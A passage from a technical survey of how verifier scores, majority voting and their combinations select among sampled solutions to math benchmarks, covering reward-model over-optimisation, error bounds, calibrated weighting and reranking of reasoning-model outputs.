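That inference is doubtful, because variance depends on both tails of the score distribution and best-of-n uses only the upper one. On GSM8K, the wrong solutions' upper tail was shorter than their lower tail with all six reward models. Much of their extra variance therefore comes from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. The scores also fit a Gaussian poorly. For MATH solutions generated by Pythia-12B and scored by the reward model RAMO, the correct solutions' scores passed a statistical test for a Gaussian distribution on 47% of problems, and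 the wrong solutions' scores passed on under 5%. Skewed distributions fitted better. The general theory allows them, but the formula for n* does not.

Average accuracy did not collapse either, and with four of the reward models it rose steadily from 32 candidates to 8,192. But accuracy fell steeply over the same range on the problems that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, much as it did in the invented benchmark with 20 hard problems.

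The size of that fall is uncertain because draws of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 overlap heavily, so the verifier selects the pool's highest-scoring solution in most of them. If that solution is wrong, accuracy on the problem will be near zero. Problems chosen because their accuracy declined will include some where a wrong solution happened to score highest, and a fresh pool of 10,000 might not show the same decline.

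### Stopping early

If more candidates can do harm, a program could stop before it reaches that point. It doesn't know which solutions are correct, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two distributions from the scores alone:

1. Draw and score at least 32 candidates.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores, and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct solutions.
3. If the lower curve is wider, calculate n* from the fitted means and standard deviations.
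4. Stop if the number of candidates has reached n*. Otherwise draw more and repeat, up to the planned limit.

The program then submits the highest-scoring candidate so far. The table shows accuracy in percent. In each group, every column after the first uses a limit of 8,192 candidates.

| Reward model | All problems: n = 32 | No stopping | Early stopping | Hacking cases: n = 32 | No stopping | Early stopping | Samples saved |
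|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 27.6% |
| Skywork, 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.0% |
| Skywork, 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 27.9% |
| Allen AI, 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32.0% |

The rule saves between a fifth and a third of the samples with almost no reduction in overall accuracy, so its benefit is mainly less computation. On the hacking cases, it recovers less than half of the loss, and stopping at 32 samples would have done better. The rule stops too late on these cases, as one would expect if n* often lies well beyond the peak.

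The rule can also mistake one group of solutions for the other. Wrong solutions had the higher mean on 11% of the pairs, but this usually only prevents the rule from stopping. Stopping does harm when the correct solutions have the lower mean and the wider spread, because accuracy would have recovered in a larger pool. This happened on only 1.4% of the pairs. Requiring a gap of at least 1 between the means would reduce that to 0.4%, but the rule would then be active on 57% of the pairs instead of 71%. A gap of 1 is also not comparable across reward models, because their scores have different scales.

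A more basic limit is that scores alone aren't enough to identify an adversarial solution. In the worked problem, a few solutions score 0.99, above a cluster at 0.9, just as we would expect if those few were the best. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, such as how many candidates agree on the answer, which voting adds.

### Over-optimisation and distance from the generator

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, studied a more general version of the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models that follow everyday instructions. They wanted to measure how true quality changes as selection pressure increases. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million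 to 3 billion parameters. The smaller models then selected responses, and the large model's "gold" score was treated as their true quality.

To compare pools of different sizes, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the submitted responses have moved from what the generator normally writes. For best-of-n it has a simple formula. Give each response a rank u, the share of the generator's responses that it outscores. For a random response, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of n, the density of u is $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the divergence:

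$$D = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is 1.4 with ten candidates, 3.6 with a hundred, 5.9 with a thousand and 10.0 with 60,000. It grows so slowly because each further step up the ranking takes many times more samples. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are positive constants fitted for each reward model. They arrived at this formula using pools of up to 1,000 and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. That is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after the fact.

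The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The decline is very gradual when measured in candidates. A curve that peaks at ten candidates loses all its gain by about 740, whereas the worked problem returns to its starting accuracy at 120. If a curve peaks at 400, as OpenAI's did on GSM8K, 3,200 candidates would still give about 96% of the peak gain.

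Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they lost less at any given distance, and more training data also helped. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues tried only two generator sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

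They explain the results with a classification of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The mildest kind, regressional, needs nothing more than noise. If a score is the true quality X plus independent Gaussian noise Z, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

points of quality. When quality and noise vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. The gain is disappointing, but it never turns into a loss.

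Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal kind, in which selection reaches responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. The adversarial kind, in their sense, requires a generator that manipulates the score, and they thought their models were too weak to do that. Cobbe and colleagues' "adversarial solutions" are not adversarial in this classification, because selection finds them without any attempt to manipulate the score.

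The formula worked well on instructions but is less suited to mathematics. The gold score can fall without limit, but accuracy can't go below zero, so the formula could describe accuracy only over a limited range. It also describes an average over many prompts, and the curve for a single problem with a right answer can be much steeper.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of training data to the picture. They treat the true quality of possible responses as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Given M comparisons, of which a share r concerns responses relevant to the prompt, they prove that the gain can't exceed roughly

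$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(rM)\}}$$

Once the divergence D exceeds ln(rM), the comparisons contain no further information that selection can use. Since D is about ln n − 1 for best-of-n, the useful number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to rM, the number of relevant comparisons. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and selection models of up to 4 billion parameters, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gain. The prompts included some mathematics, but the gold model gave graded scores rather than judging whether final answers were correct.

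### A bound from the verifier's error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how much accuracy best-of-n could lose in the worst case. Their bound has two ingredients. One is the verifier's mean squared error ε² on the generator's own solutions. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which says how rarely the generator writes good solutions. (It isn't the same as pass@n.) If a share p of the solutions is correct and any correct solution will do, C is 1/p. Up to constant factors, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is at most

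$$e^{-n/C} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

As n grows, the exponential term, which is the risk that the pool has no correct solution, soon becomes negligible, while the square-root term, which is the risk of selecting an incorrect solution, keeps growing. The best n is around C ln(1/ε), where ε is the verifier's error, so a more accurate verifier can make use of only slightly more candidates.

The worked problem can serve as a check if its scores are changed to 1 for correct solutions, 0 for ordinary mistakes and just above 1 for adversarial solutions, which keeps the ranking the same. ε² is then 0.01, C is 3.3, and the estimated best n is about 8, close to the true peak of 10. The error term is 0.32 at ten candidates, where the actual chance of drawing an adversarial solution is 0.10, and 1 at a hundred, where the chance is 0.63.

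With the original scores, the bound is nearly useless. Because the ordinary mistakes score 0.5 instead of 0, ε² rises to 0.185 and the error term passes 1 at six candidates, even though best-of-n would select the same solutions. Squared error penalises a verifier for scores that never affect the choice, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure. They also prove that best-of-n loses about as much as the error term allows on some problems, but these were constructed to be bad and are not typical.

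### Cautious selection

Huang and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't always take the top score. It gives candidate i, with score $s_i$, the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s_i-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where λ is the cutoff that makes the weights average 1, and β, unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' formula, sets the degree of caution. The program then picks a candidate at random, with chances in proportion to the weights. A high score still helps, but a rare solution can't win every time merely by scoring highest. Beyond a certain pool size, drawing more candidates hardly changes the odds.

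On the worked problem with a large pool, β = 0.05 gives a cutoff of 0.74. The rule then gives ordinary mistakes no weight and picks a correct solution 95% of the time, while best-of-n almost never does at this pool size. With β = 0.001, the rule is barely conservative, and its accuracy is 10%. Using this method therefore means having to choose β instead of n.

Huang and colleagues tested both rules with 8,192 candidates on GSM8K and on 512 MATH problems. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to a single solution, as a percentage of the generator's own accuracy. OASST is a small, older reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and ArmoRM is the reward model Brown and colleagues used.

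| Benchmark | Generator | OASST, best-of-n | OASST, cautious | ArmoRM, best-of-n | ArmoRM, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| GSM8K | Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| MATH | Phi-3-Mini | +3.3 | +3.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |
| MATH | Phi-3-Small | −4.9 | −1.9 | +8.4 | +12.7 |
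| MATH | Mistral-7B | −20.1 | +10.3 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With OASST, best-of-n was worse than a single random solution in six of the seven rows. The cautious rule removed most of that loss but produced only small gains, so a better verifier helped far more than a better rule. With ArmoRM, best-of-n came out ahead on GSM8K for all four generators, and the results on MATH were mixed, with standard errors of 3 to 10 points. The comparison also favours the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β while keeping best-of-n at 8,192 candidates.

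The paper gives a theoretical reason to expect a small difference. When a solution is simply right or wrong, best-of-n is already close to optimal if n is well chosen. The paper predicts that caution will matter more when the grading covers the whole proof as well as the final answer, but leaves that test to future work.

### Predictions still to test on mathematics

None of these studies used a verifier trained specifically to check mathematics, such as the process verifiers of Lightman and colleagues or the Qwen team. Training on the generator's own convincing mistakes, as Lightman and colleagues did, should leave fewer wrong solutions with very high scores. If so, accuracy with their verifier would peak at a larger n or not at all, which fits its continued gains up to 1,860 candidates. Testing this directly would require separate score distributions for correct and wrong solutions to each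 problem.

Yano and colleagues also did not check n* against the observed peak on individual real problems. They made that comparison only with simulated scores, and with real scores they report the accuracy after stopping. A fair test would estimate n* from one pool of solutions and look for the peak in another. Gao and colleagues' formula could be tested similarly by fitting α and β to a mathematics verifier's accuracy on small pools and then predicting its accuracy on much larger ones, as they did with instructions.

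## Combining verifier scores with votes

Researchers have looked for ways to combine best-of-n, which does not use the number of candidates that agree on an answer, with majority voting, which uses only that number.

### What a vote settles on

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as n grows, a majority vote converges to the answer the generator gives most often. When n is very large, voting therefore solves exactly the problems where that answer is correct.

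How fast this happens depends on the margin γ, the difference in probability between the most common answer and the runner-up. If m different answers are possible, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) shows that the vote returns the most common one with a probability of at least

$$1-(m-1)\,e^{-n\gamma^2/2}$$

Google's report on its Minerva models, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), estimates that identifying the model's most common answer with 95% confidence can take about 4/γ² samples, where γ is that answer's margin over the runner-up. That is 100 samples for a margin of 20 percentage points, 400 for 10 points and 10,000 for 2 points.

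In the preceding section's worked problem, 30% of the generator's solutions are correct. If the wrong answers are scattered, with none above 5%, the right answer is almost certain to win a vote among 100 candidates. But if a single wrong answer accounts for 40% of the solutions, the vote is right only 11% of the time with 100 candidates and less than 1% of the time with 400, because the right answer is less likely to lead by chance in a larger pool.

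On many benchmark problems, the selection rule makes no difference. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, drew 128 solutions to each of the 500 MATH test problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On more than half of the problems, all 128 solutions were correct. On roughly 100, none was correct, though the true number must be somewhat lower because they report accuracies above 80%. That leaves perhaps 150 problems on which the selection rule matters, so even a large improvement in selection raises overall accuracy by only a few points.

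### Pooling scores by answer

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer. In the worked problem, correct solutions score 0.9, ordinary mistakes 0.5 and the 1% of adversarial solutions 0.99. Suppose again that 40% of the solutions are ordinary mistakes with the same wrong answer, and that the adversarial solutions have a different answer. A pool of 400 then contains about 120 correct solutions with a total score of 108, 160 with the common wrong answer and a total of 80, and four adversarial solutions with a total of about 4.

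| Candidates | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 11% | 89% |
| 400 | 2% | 1% | 99% |

Best-of-n picks an adversarial solution, and majority voting picks the answer produced by the common mistake. Weighted voting avoids both errors here because the four adversarial solutions' high scores add up to less than the scores of the 120 others, and the solutions that make the common mistake have low scores.

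Summing the scores for each answer would still fail if the common mistake became common enough. If the mistake made up 54% of the solutions, its total would match that of the correct answer, because 0.54 × 0.5 equals 0.30 × 0.9. Summing also works against rare correct answers. OpenAI's process verifier picked a correct solution to the tan 100° problem from a pool that probably held only about two correct ones. The scores of two solutions can total at most 2, which a common wrong answer would easily exceed even with low scores.

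### Weighted voting on grade-school problems

In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed weighted voting, which they called "voting verifier", as part of a method named DiVeRSe. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K problem, 20 from each of five prompts with different worked examples. As the verifier, they trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller language model than the generators, on solutions to only 1,000 problems. The table gives accuracy in percent for three OpenAI generators.

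| Generator | Majority voting | Best-of-100 | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

Weighted voting performed best with all three models. With code-davinci-002, best-of-100 scored 14 points lower than unweighted voting, yet weighting the votes by the same verifier scores improved the result. A verifier can evidently be too unreliable to pick the single best solution and still be informative when its scores are summed over many solutions.

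In one problem, Mark pays $5,400 for packs of cards and gets cards worth $6,500. Voting selected $6,500 as his profit, which is the value of the cards without subtracting the cost. The verifier scored a solution with that answer at 62% and a solution with the correct answer, $1,100, at 91%.

The paper's headline result, a rise from 74.4% to 83.2%, overstates the verifier's contribution because the 74.4% comes from a different model, PaLM-540B, with majority voting. With code-davinci-002, majority voting over 100 solutions from a single prompt scored 76.7%. Using five prompts raised this to 80.0%, and weighting the votes by verifier score added another 2.3 points, or about 30 problems.

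DiVeRSe also trains the verifier on step labels. A simple rule produces these labels without human annotation or extra sampling. All steps of a solution with the right answer count as correct. In a wrong solution, the program compares each step's intermediate result with those in the correct solutions to the same problem. The first step with no match, and every step after it, counts as incorrect. If the correct solutions calculate 7, then 9, then 18, a solution that calculates 7, 9 and 8 goes wrong at its third step. The rule penalises a sound but unusual method, and it accepts a wrong step that happens to produce a familiar number. DeepMind and the Math-Shepherd researchers also tested this string-matching rule.

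On GSM8K the step labels added 0.3 points with davinci and 1.3 with text-davinci-002. The gain with code-davinci-002 is uncertain, between 0 and 0.9 points, because the paper gives the full method's accuracy as 82.3% in one place and 83.2% in another.

### How much weight a score deserves

Li and colleagues weighted each candidate's vote by its verifier score. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the weights for picking the answer most likely to be right, given all the candidates and their scores.

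Suppose the true answer is a. Every candidate ending in a is then correct, and every other candidate is wrong. Write $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ for how often correct and wrong solutions receive the score s, q for the generator's chance of being right, and m for the number of different answers in the pool. If all wrong answers are equally likely, a candidate ending in a has probability $q f_1(s)$, and any other candidate has probability $\frac{1-q}{m-1} f_0(s)$. Multiplying these over the pool and taking logarithms leaves a weighted vote, in which candidate i has the weight

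$$w_i = \ln\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)} + \ln\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

For a generator that is right 30% of the time and a pool with five different answers, the second term is 0.54. If a score is four times as common among correct solutions as among wrong ones, the first term is 1.39 and the weight is 1.93. If a score is ten times as common among wrong solutions as among correct ones, the weight is −1.76, and each solution with that score lowers its answer's total. In plain weighted voting, even the worst solution adds something to its answer's total.

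When the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and all candidates have the same weight. Majority voting is then the best rule under these assumptions, provided q is above 1/m.

The derivation relies on strong assumptions, though. It assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, which excludes cases where a single wrong answer accounts for 40% of the solutions. Voting already does well when wrong answers are scattered in this way. The derivation also treats the scores as independent evidence, but a mistake that receives a high score once will probably receive one each time the generator repeats it.

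#### Calibration

On a new problem, nobody knows q or the two score distributions. Kuang and colleagues therefore fit a weighting function beforehand, on problems with known answers and separately for each pair of generator and verifier. Two simple formulas worked best:

$$w = \ln\frac{s}{1-s} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b} \qquad\text{or}\qquad w = s - b$$

The second formula subtracts b from each solution's score before adding up the scores for each answer, so a solution counts in favour of its answer only if it scores above b. The value used was the one that gave the highest accuracy on the calibration problems. Setting b to zero gives plain weighted voting. The best b was above zero for all five generators, which suggests that plain weighted voting gives too much credit for repetition. In the worked problem, b = 0.6 would give each ordinary mistake a weight of −0.1, so the common wrong answer could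 not win however often it appeared.

Kuang and colleagues also tried estimating every term of the derived weight, but this did worse than the simple formulas. The score distributions differ a lot from problem to problem, and for most verifiers the estimates of q were off by more than 0.2 on average. In a simulation where the verifier had the same score distributions on every problem, estimating every term did better than the simple formulas, so the worse results seem to come from estimation error.

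The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five generators with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. "Calibrated" refers to the logarithmic formula. The first group of results uses 32 candidates on problems from MATH's training set, and the second uses 112 candidates on 300 of the 500 test problems.

| Process verifier | MATH: vote | Best-of-n | Weighted | Calibrated | MATH500: vote | Best-of-n | Weighted | Calibrated |
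|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PRM800K | 57.1 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 57.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral | 57.1 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek | 57.1 | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 53.3 | 50.1 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Skywork, 1.5B | 59.2 | 65.3 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 53.3 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 59.7 |

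Calibrated voting beat majority voting and best-of-n in all ten comparisons, and plain weighted voting in nine. Its average lead over plain weighted voting is 2.0 points on the training problems and 0.8 on the test problems. The test result is the more relevant one, because at least the PRM800K verifier had already trained on solutions to MATH's training problems. A lead of 0.8 points is also small for a test with only 300 problems. (The higher vote in the Skywork row can't be due to the verifier, so that row must use different solutions or problems for some generators.)

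Most of the gain from calibration came with the two DeepSeek models. With Qwen-PRM-7B on the training problems, calibration added 5.2 and 6.1 points over plain weighted voting for these models and at most 0.6 for the other three generators. Oddly, the larger DeepSeek model also scored lower than the smaller one under majority voting, 51.9% against 54.1%. Something in the set-up, such as a length limit that cut off long solutions, may have produced many poor candidates that negative weights could then remove, though the paper doesn't examine this.

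Kuang and colleagues emphasise the saving in computation. Averaged over 35 pairs of generator and verifier, the calibrated vote matched plain weighted voting with 37.1% of the computation on the training problems and 21.3% on the test problems. These savings seem much larger than the gains in accuracy because adding samples barely raises accuracy at that stage. When quadrupling the pool adds less than a percentage point, any slightly more accurate rule will appear to save most of the samples.

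Calibration takes little compute by comparison. Kuang and colleagues calculate that 127 queries save as much compute as it takes to process 100 calibration problems. Those problems need known answers, and a new generator or verifier requires a new fit. However, the fit may carry over between subjects. Across 11 subjects, most of them outside mathematics, calibrating on one subject and testing on the rest gave an average of 58.2%, compared with 57.6% for plain weighted voting.

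### Counting votes first, then choosing by score

Another approach uses the votes only to remove rare answers. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) groups the candidates by final answer, discards every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α, and submits the remaining answer with the highest score. In 2021, OpenAI used the same two filters in the opposite order, first selecting the top-ranked samples and then voting among them.

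In the worked problem with 400 candidates, a threshold of 3% requires 12 votes. The adversarial answer has about four, so it almost never passes. The correct answer passes and has the highest score of those left, even if all the ordinary mistakes share one answer. But if only 1% of the solutions were correct, the threshold would almost always discard the correct answer.

The filter works because a verifier with a small average error can't be badly wrong about a common answer. If it overrates an answer by Δ, and the generator gives that answer with probability at least α, this adds at least αΔ² to the mean squared error ε². So Δ is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\alpha}$. This limit doesn't hold for rarer answers, and best-of-n samples more of them as the pool grows.

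Di and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let p be the generator's chance of giving the correct answer. With α set to three quarters of p, and a pool of at least $\frac{16}{p}\ln\frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$ candidates (about 310 if p is 30% and ε² is 0.01), the expected shortfall from perfect accuracy is at most about

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the verifier's error on the correct answer. Unlike the bound for best-of-n from Huang and colleagues, this one doesn't get worse as n grows. Di and colleagues also prove that no rule can improve on theirs by more than such factors in the worst case.

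The guarantee assumes that each problem has one correct answer and that the threshold suits p. In practice p is unknown and varies between problems, so a single α will be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

They also prove that weighted voting can fail in a large pool even with a perfect verifier. In their example, an answer worth half credit appears four times as often as the correct one, so its total score is twice as large. This would not happen under right-or-wrong grading, because a perfect verifier would give every wrong answer zero. But real verifiers do give middling scores to wrong solutions, which can cause the same failure.

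Di and colleagues tested the rule with solutions from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and a mathematical reward model, AceMath-7B-RM. They drew 2,000 candidates per problem for GSM8K and 500 for the other two benchmarks. They scored each answer by the average reward of its solutions, so their best-of-n baseline chooses the answer with the highest average, which differs slightly from the usual best-of-n rule. The table gives accuracy in percent when only one answer may be submitted.

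| Rule | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 82.7 | 86.4 | 36.7 |
| Highest average score | 83.6 | 83.6 | 53.3 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.3% | 85.3 | 86.0 | 56.7 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.7% | 85.9 | 86.6 | 56.7 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 1.5% | 86.2 | 87.4 | 50.0 |

Voting was much better than the scores on MATH500 and much worse on AIME, which is harder. Best-of-Majority came close to the better of the two on both benchmarks, or slightly exceeded it, so it is useful when one doesn't know in advance which will do better. Its lead over the better one was one problem out of 30 on AIME and at most five problems on MATH500. The GSM8K percentages match a subset of 341 problems, where the lead was up to nine. The best threshold varied between benchmarks, and a strict one lowered accuracy on AIME, where correct answers are presumably rarer.

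Han and colleagues propose two further rules. Their Hybrid Majority Reward Vote accepts the most common answer if it has at least half the votes, and otherwise uses best-of-n. Their Weighted Reward-Frequency Vote averages each answer's scores and counts its votes, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across the answers, and adds them with equal weight.

The two rules choose different answers to the invented pencil problem. The first accepts the wrong answer, 14, because it has four of the eight votes. Under the second, 14 has the most votes but the lowest average score, while the adversarial answer, 9, has the highest average score but the fewest votes, and both get a combined score of 0.50. The correct answer, 11, is second on both measures and wins with 0.66.

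Han and colleagues tested both rules with up to 128 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On MATH and GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, both rules beat majority voting and best-of-n with all three process verifiers tested, and the second rule was usually more reliable. They caution that combining scores with votes may not help, and could even do harm, when majority voting performs poorly.

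Neither Han and colleagues nor Di and colleagues tested plain weighted voting. Their results show that combining votes with scores can beat using either alone, but not that the newer rules improve on adding up the scores for each answer.

### When weighting helps

Reports on weighted voting seem to conflict. Li and colleagues gained 16 points over best-of-n by using it with code-davinci-002, but the gain in DeepMind's 2022 study was about 1 point. Lightman and colleagues found in 2023 that it made no noticeable difference with OpenAI's process verifier.

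The strength of the verifier explains much of this. In Kuang and colleagues' results on the 300 test problems, weighted voting beat best-of-n by 5.8 points with the verifier that had the lowest best-of-n score and lost by 1.8 points with the one that had the highest. Across all five verifiers, weighted voting's advantage fell as the best-of-n score rose, and the results on the training problems follow the same pattern. A low best-of-n score leaves more room for a gain, which explains part of the pattern, but that wouldn't make weighted voting lose with the strongest verifiers.

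The earlier studies also fit this pattern. Used alone, the verifier in DiVeRSe was 14 points less accurate than a vote. OpenAI's process verifier was almost 9 points more accurate than a vote, and its accuracy was still rising at 1,860 candidates, so there were probably few adversarial solutions with top scores for pooling to dilute.

Weighted voting gains less over majority voting when the verifier is weaker. In the two tests, it gained only 0.3 and 0.8 points with the PRM800K verifier, compared with 3.7 and 4.0 with Qwen-PRM-7B. A weak verifier's scores are much safer as weights than as the sole basis for selection, but the resulting accuracy may be hardly better than that of majority voting.

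## Reranking the samples of reasoning models

The generators in most of these experiments wrote short solutions. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, are trained with reinforcement learning to generate long chains of reasoning before they answer. In this reasoning they often check a result, find a mistake and start again, so some of the checking a verifier would do happens before reranking.

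### Current scores

The first GSM8K verifier brought GPT-3 to about 55%. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI's top model passed the same test easily in 2023. On MATH-500, OpenAI's process verifier needed 1,860 candidates per problem to reach 78.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranks first with 96.4% in the last results on Vals AI's public leaderboard, *MATH 500* (2026). Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, leads Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) with 98.13%. A single pass through an exam of 15 or 30 questions cannot produce that figure, so it is presumably an average over repeated attempts. Vals AI no longer runs either test on new models because the scores have saturated.

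Reranking the samples of reasoning models therefore can't repeat the gains in earlier sections on these benchmarks. A model that scores 96.4% on MATH-500 gets 18 problems wrong, so even perfect selection could add at most 18 correct answers. OpenAI's process verifier once beat its outcome verifier by 29 problems.

Reranking has more room to improve accuracy on harder problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared models up to GPT-5 on competition problems and attributed the remaining gap on the harder ones to reliability. A good selection rule can help when a model solves a problem on some attempts and fails on others. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) measured the potential gain on 256 problems from AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). QwQ-32B solved 60.0% with one sample and 68.4% with a majority vote over 64. Coverage, the share of problems with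 at least one correct sample, was 85.2%, so voting captured a third of the possible gain.

### Longer and messier candidates

Lightman and colleagues discarded solutions longer than 1,024 tokens. Experimenters now commonly allow a reasoning model about 32,000 tokens, and much of what it generates is exploration. A trace may contain a page of work on a wrong idea, later abandoned, and then a sound solution. A process verifier that multiplies step scores would give the whole trace a lower score because of the abandoned page, although the answer doesn't depend on it. The traces also don't divide cleanly into steps.

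Toshniwal and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking summaries of the traces, which are much shorter but keep any backtracking and self-checking. Using complete traces brought no significant benefit in their early trials. In *TrajSelector*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead split the trace at every blank line and treat each piece as a step. They considered using BERT, an older language model, as the scorer, but it reads at most 512 tokens and many traces had more than 512 pieces.

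### Verifiers that write out a check

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write a critique before answering "Yes" or "No", and averaged each solution's score over 32 critiques. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro to write the training critiques for solutions to GSM8K training problems, and gave it a reference solution with the right answer to make the critiques more accurate. They kept only critiques with the right verdict, but this filter would not have been enough without the reference solution, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time. They then fine-tuned small Gemma models on the critiques, without the reference solutions, and mixed in some correct solutions so that the verifier was also trained to solve problems.

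One GSM8K problem shows what the critique can add. Tim replaces a 60-dollar cable package with Netflix for 10 dollars and a bundle of two 10-dollar services at a 20% discount. The candidate solution counts only one of the two services, so it prices the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16. An ordinary verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the generative verifier scored it 0.0015.

Individual critiques are less reliable than this example suggests. In another problem, a solution correctly adds 90 minutes of editing as 1.5 hours, then wrongly divides 90 by the total number of hours in the next step. The printed critique marks both steps as wrong. Averaging over 32 critiques reduces the effect of such grading errors.

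A 9-billion-parameter verifier choosing among 16 solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% for a single solution to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates. It also beat majority voting on MATH-500 and matched an ordinary verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with about five candidates. Most of the gain seems to come from the critique the verifier writes before judging a solution, since a version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately was at best slightly better than an ordinary verifier.

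Gemini 1.0 Pro is not a reasoning model, however, and its 28% on MATH-500 left far more room for improvement than there is today. When Toshniwal and colleagues had QwQ-32B check its own 64 candidates one at a time, accuracy was 69.1%, only 0.7 points above voting. QwQ-32B was not specially trained as a verifier, so a trained verifier might have done better. A generator that has already checked its work may also tend to miss the same mistakes when it checks again.

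### Comparing candidates side by side

Toshniwal and colleagues propose GenSelect, which gives a reasoning model several candidates at once and has it return the number of the best one. The method needs no training. They prompt the model to group the solutions by final answer, explain why the answers conflict, examine the remaining solutions in detail and then choose. The model can therefore take into account how many candidates agree, which it can't do when it scores each one separately.

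QwQ-32B can process about 16 summaries at a time, so Toshniwal and colleagues split 64 candidates into four groups of 16 and then compared the four winners, for a total of five comparisons. A pairwise knockout tournament would take 63 comparisons in six rounds. Group size barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% for groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

The table shows the results on the 256 AIME and HMMT problems, with 64 candidates from QwQ-32B.

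| Selection rule | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, outcome verifier | 66.8 |
| Majority voting | 68.4 |
| QwQ checks each candidate separately | 69.1 |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1 |
| GenSelect, vote over eight runs | 73.4 |
| Coverage (ceiling) | 85.2 |

The outcome verifier had beaten voting on older generators from its own family, but it scored lower than voting here. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to the verifier's training data, which came from a different distribution, and add that such verifiers tend to do worse relative to voting when the pool of samples is large.

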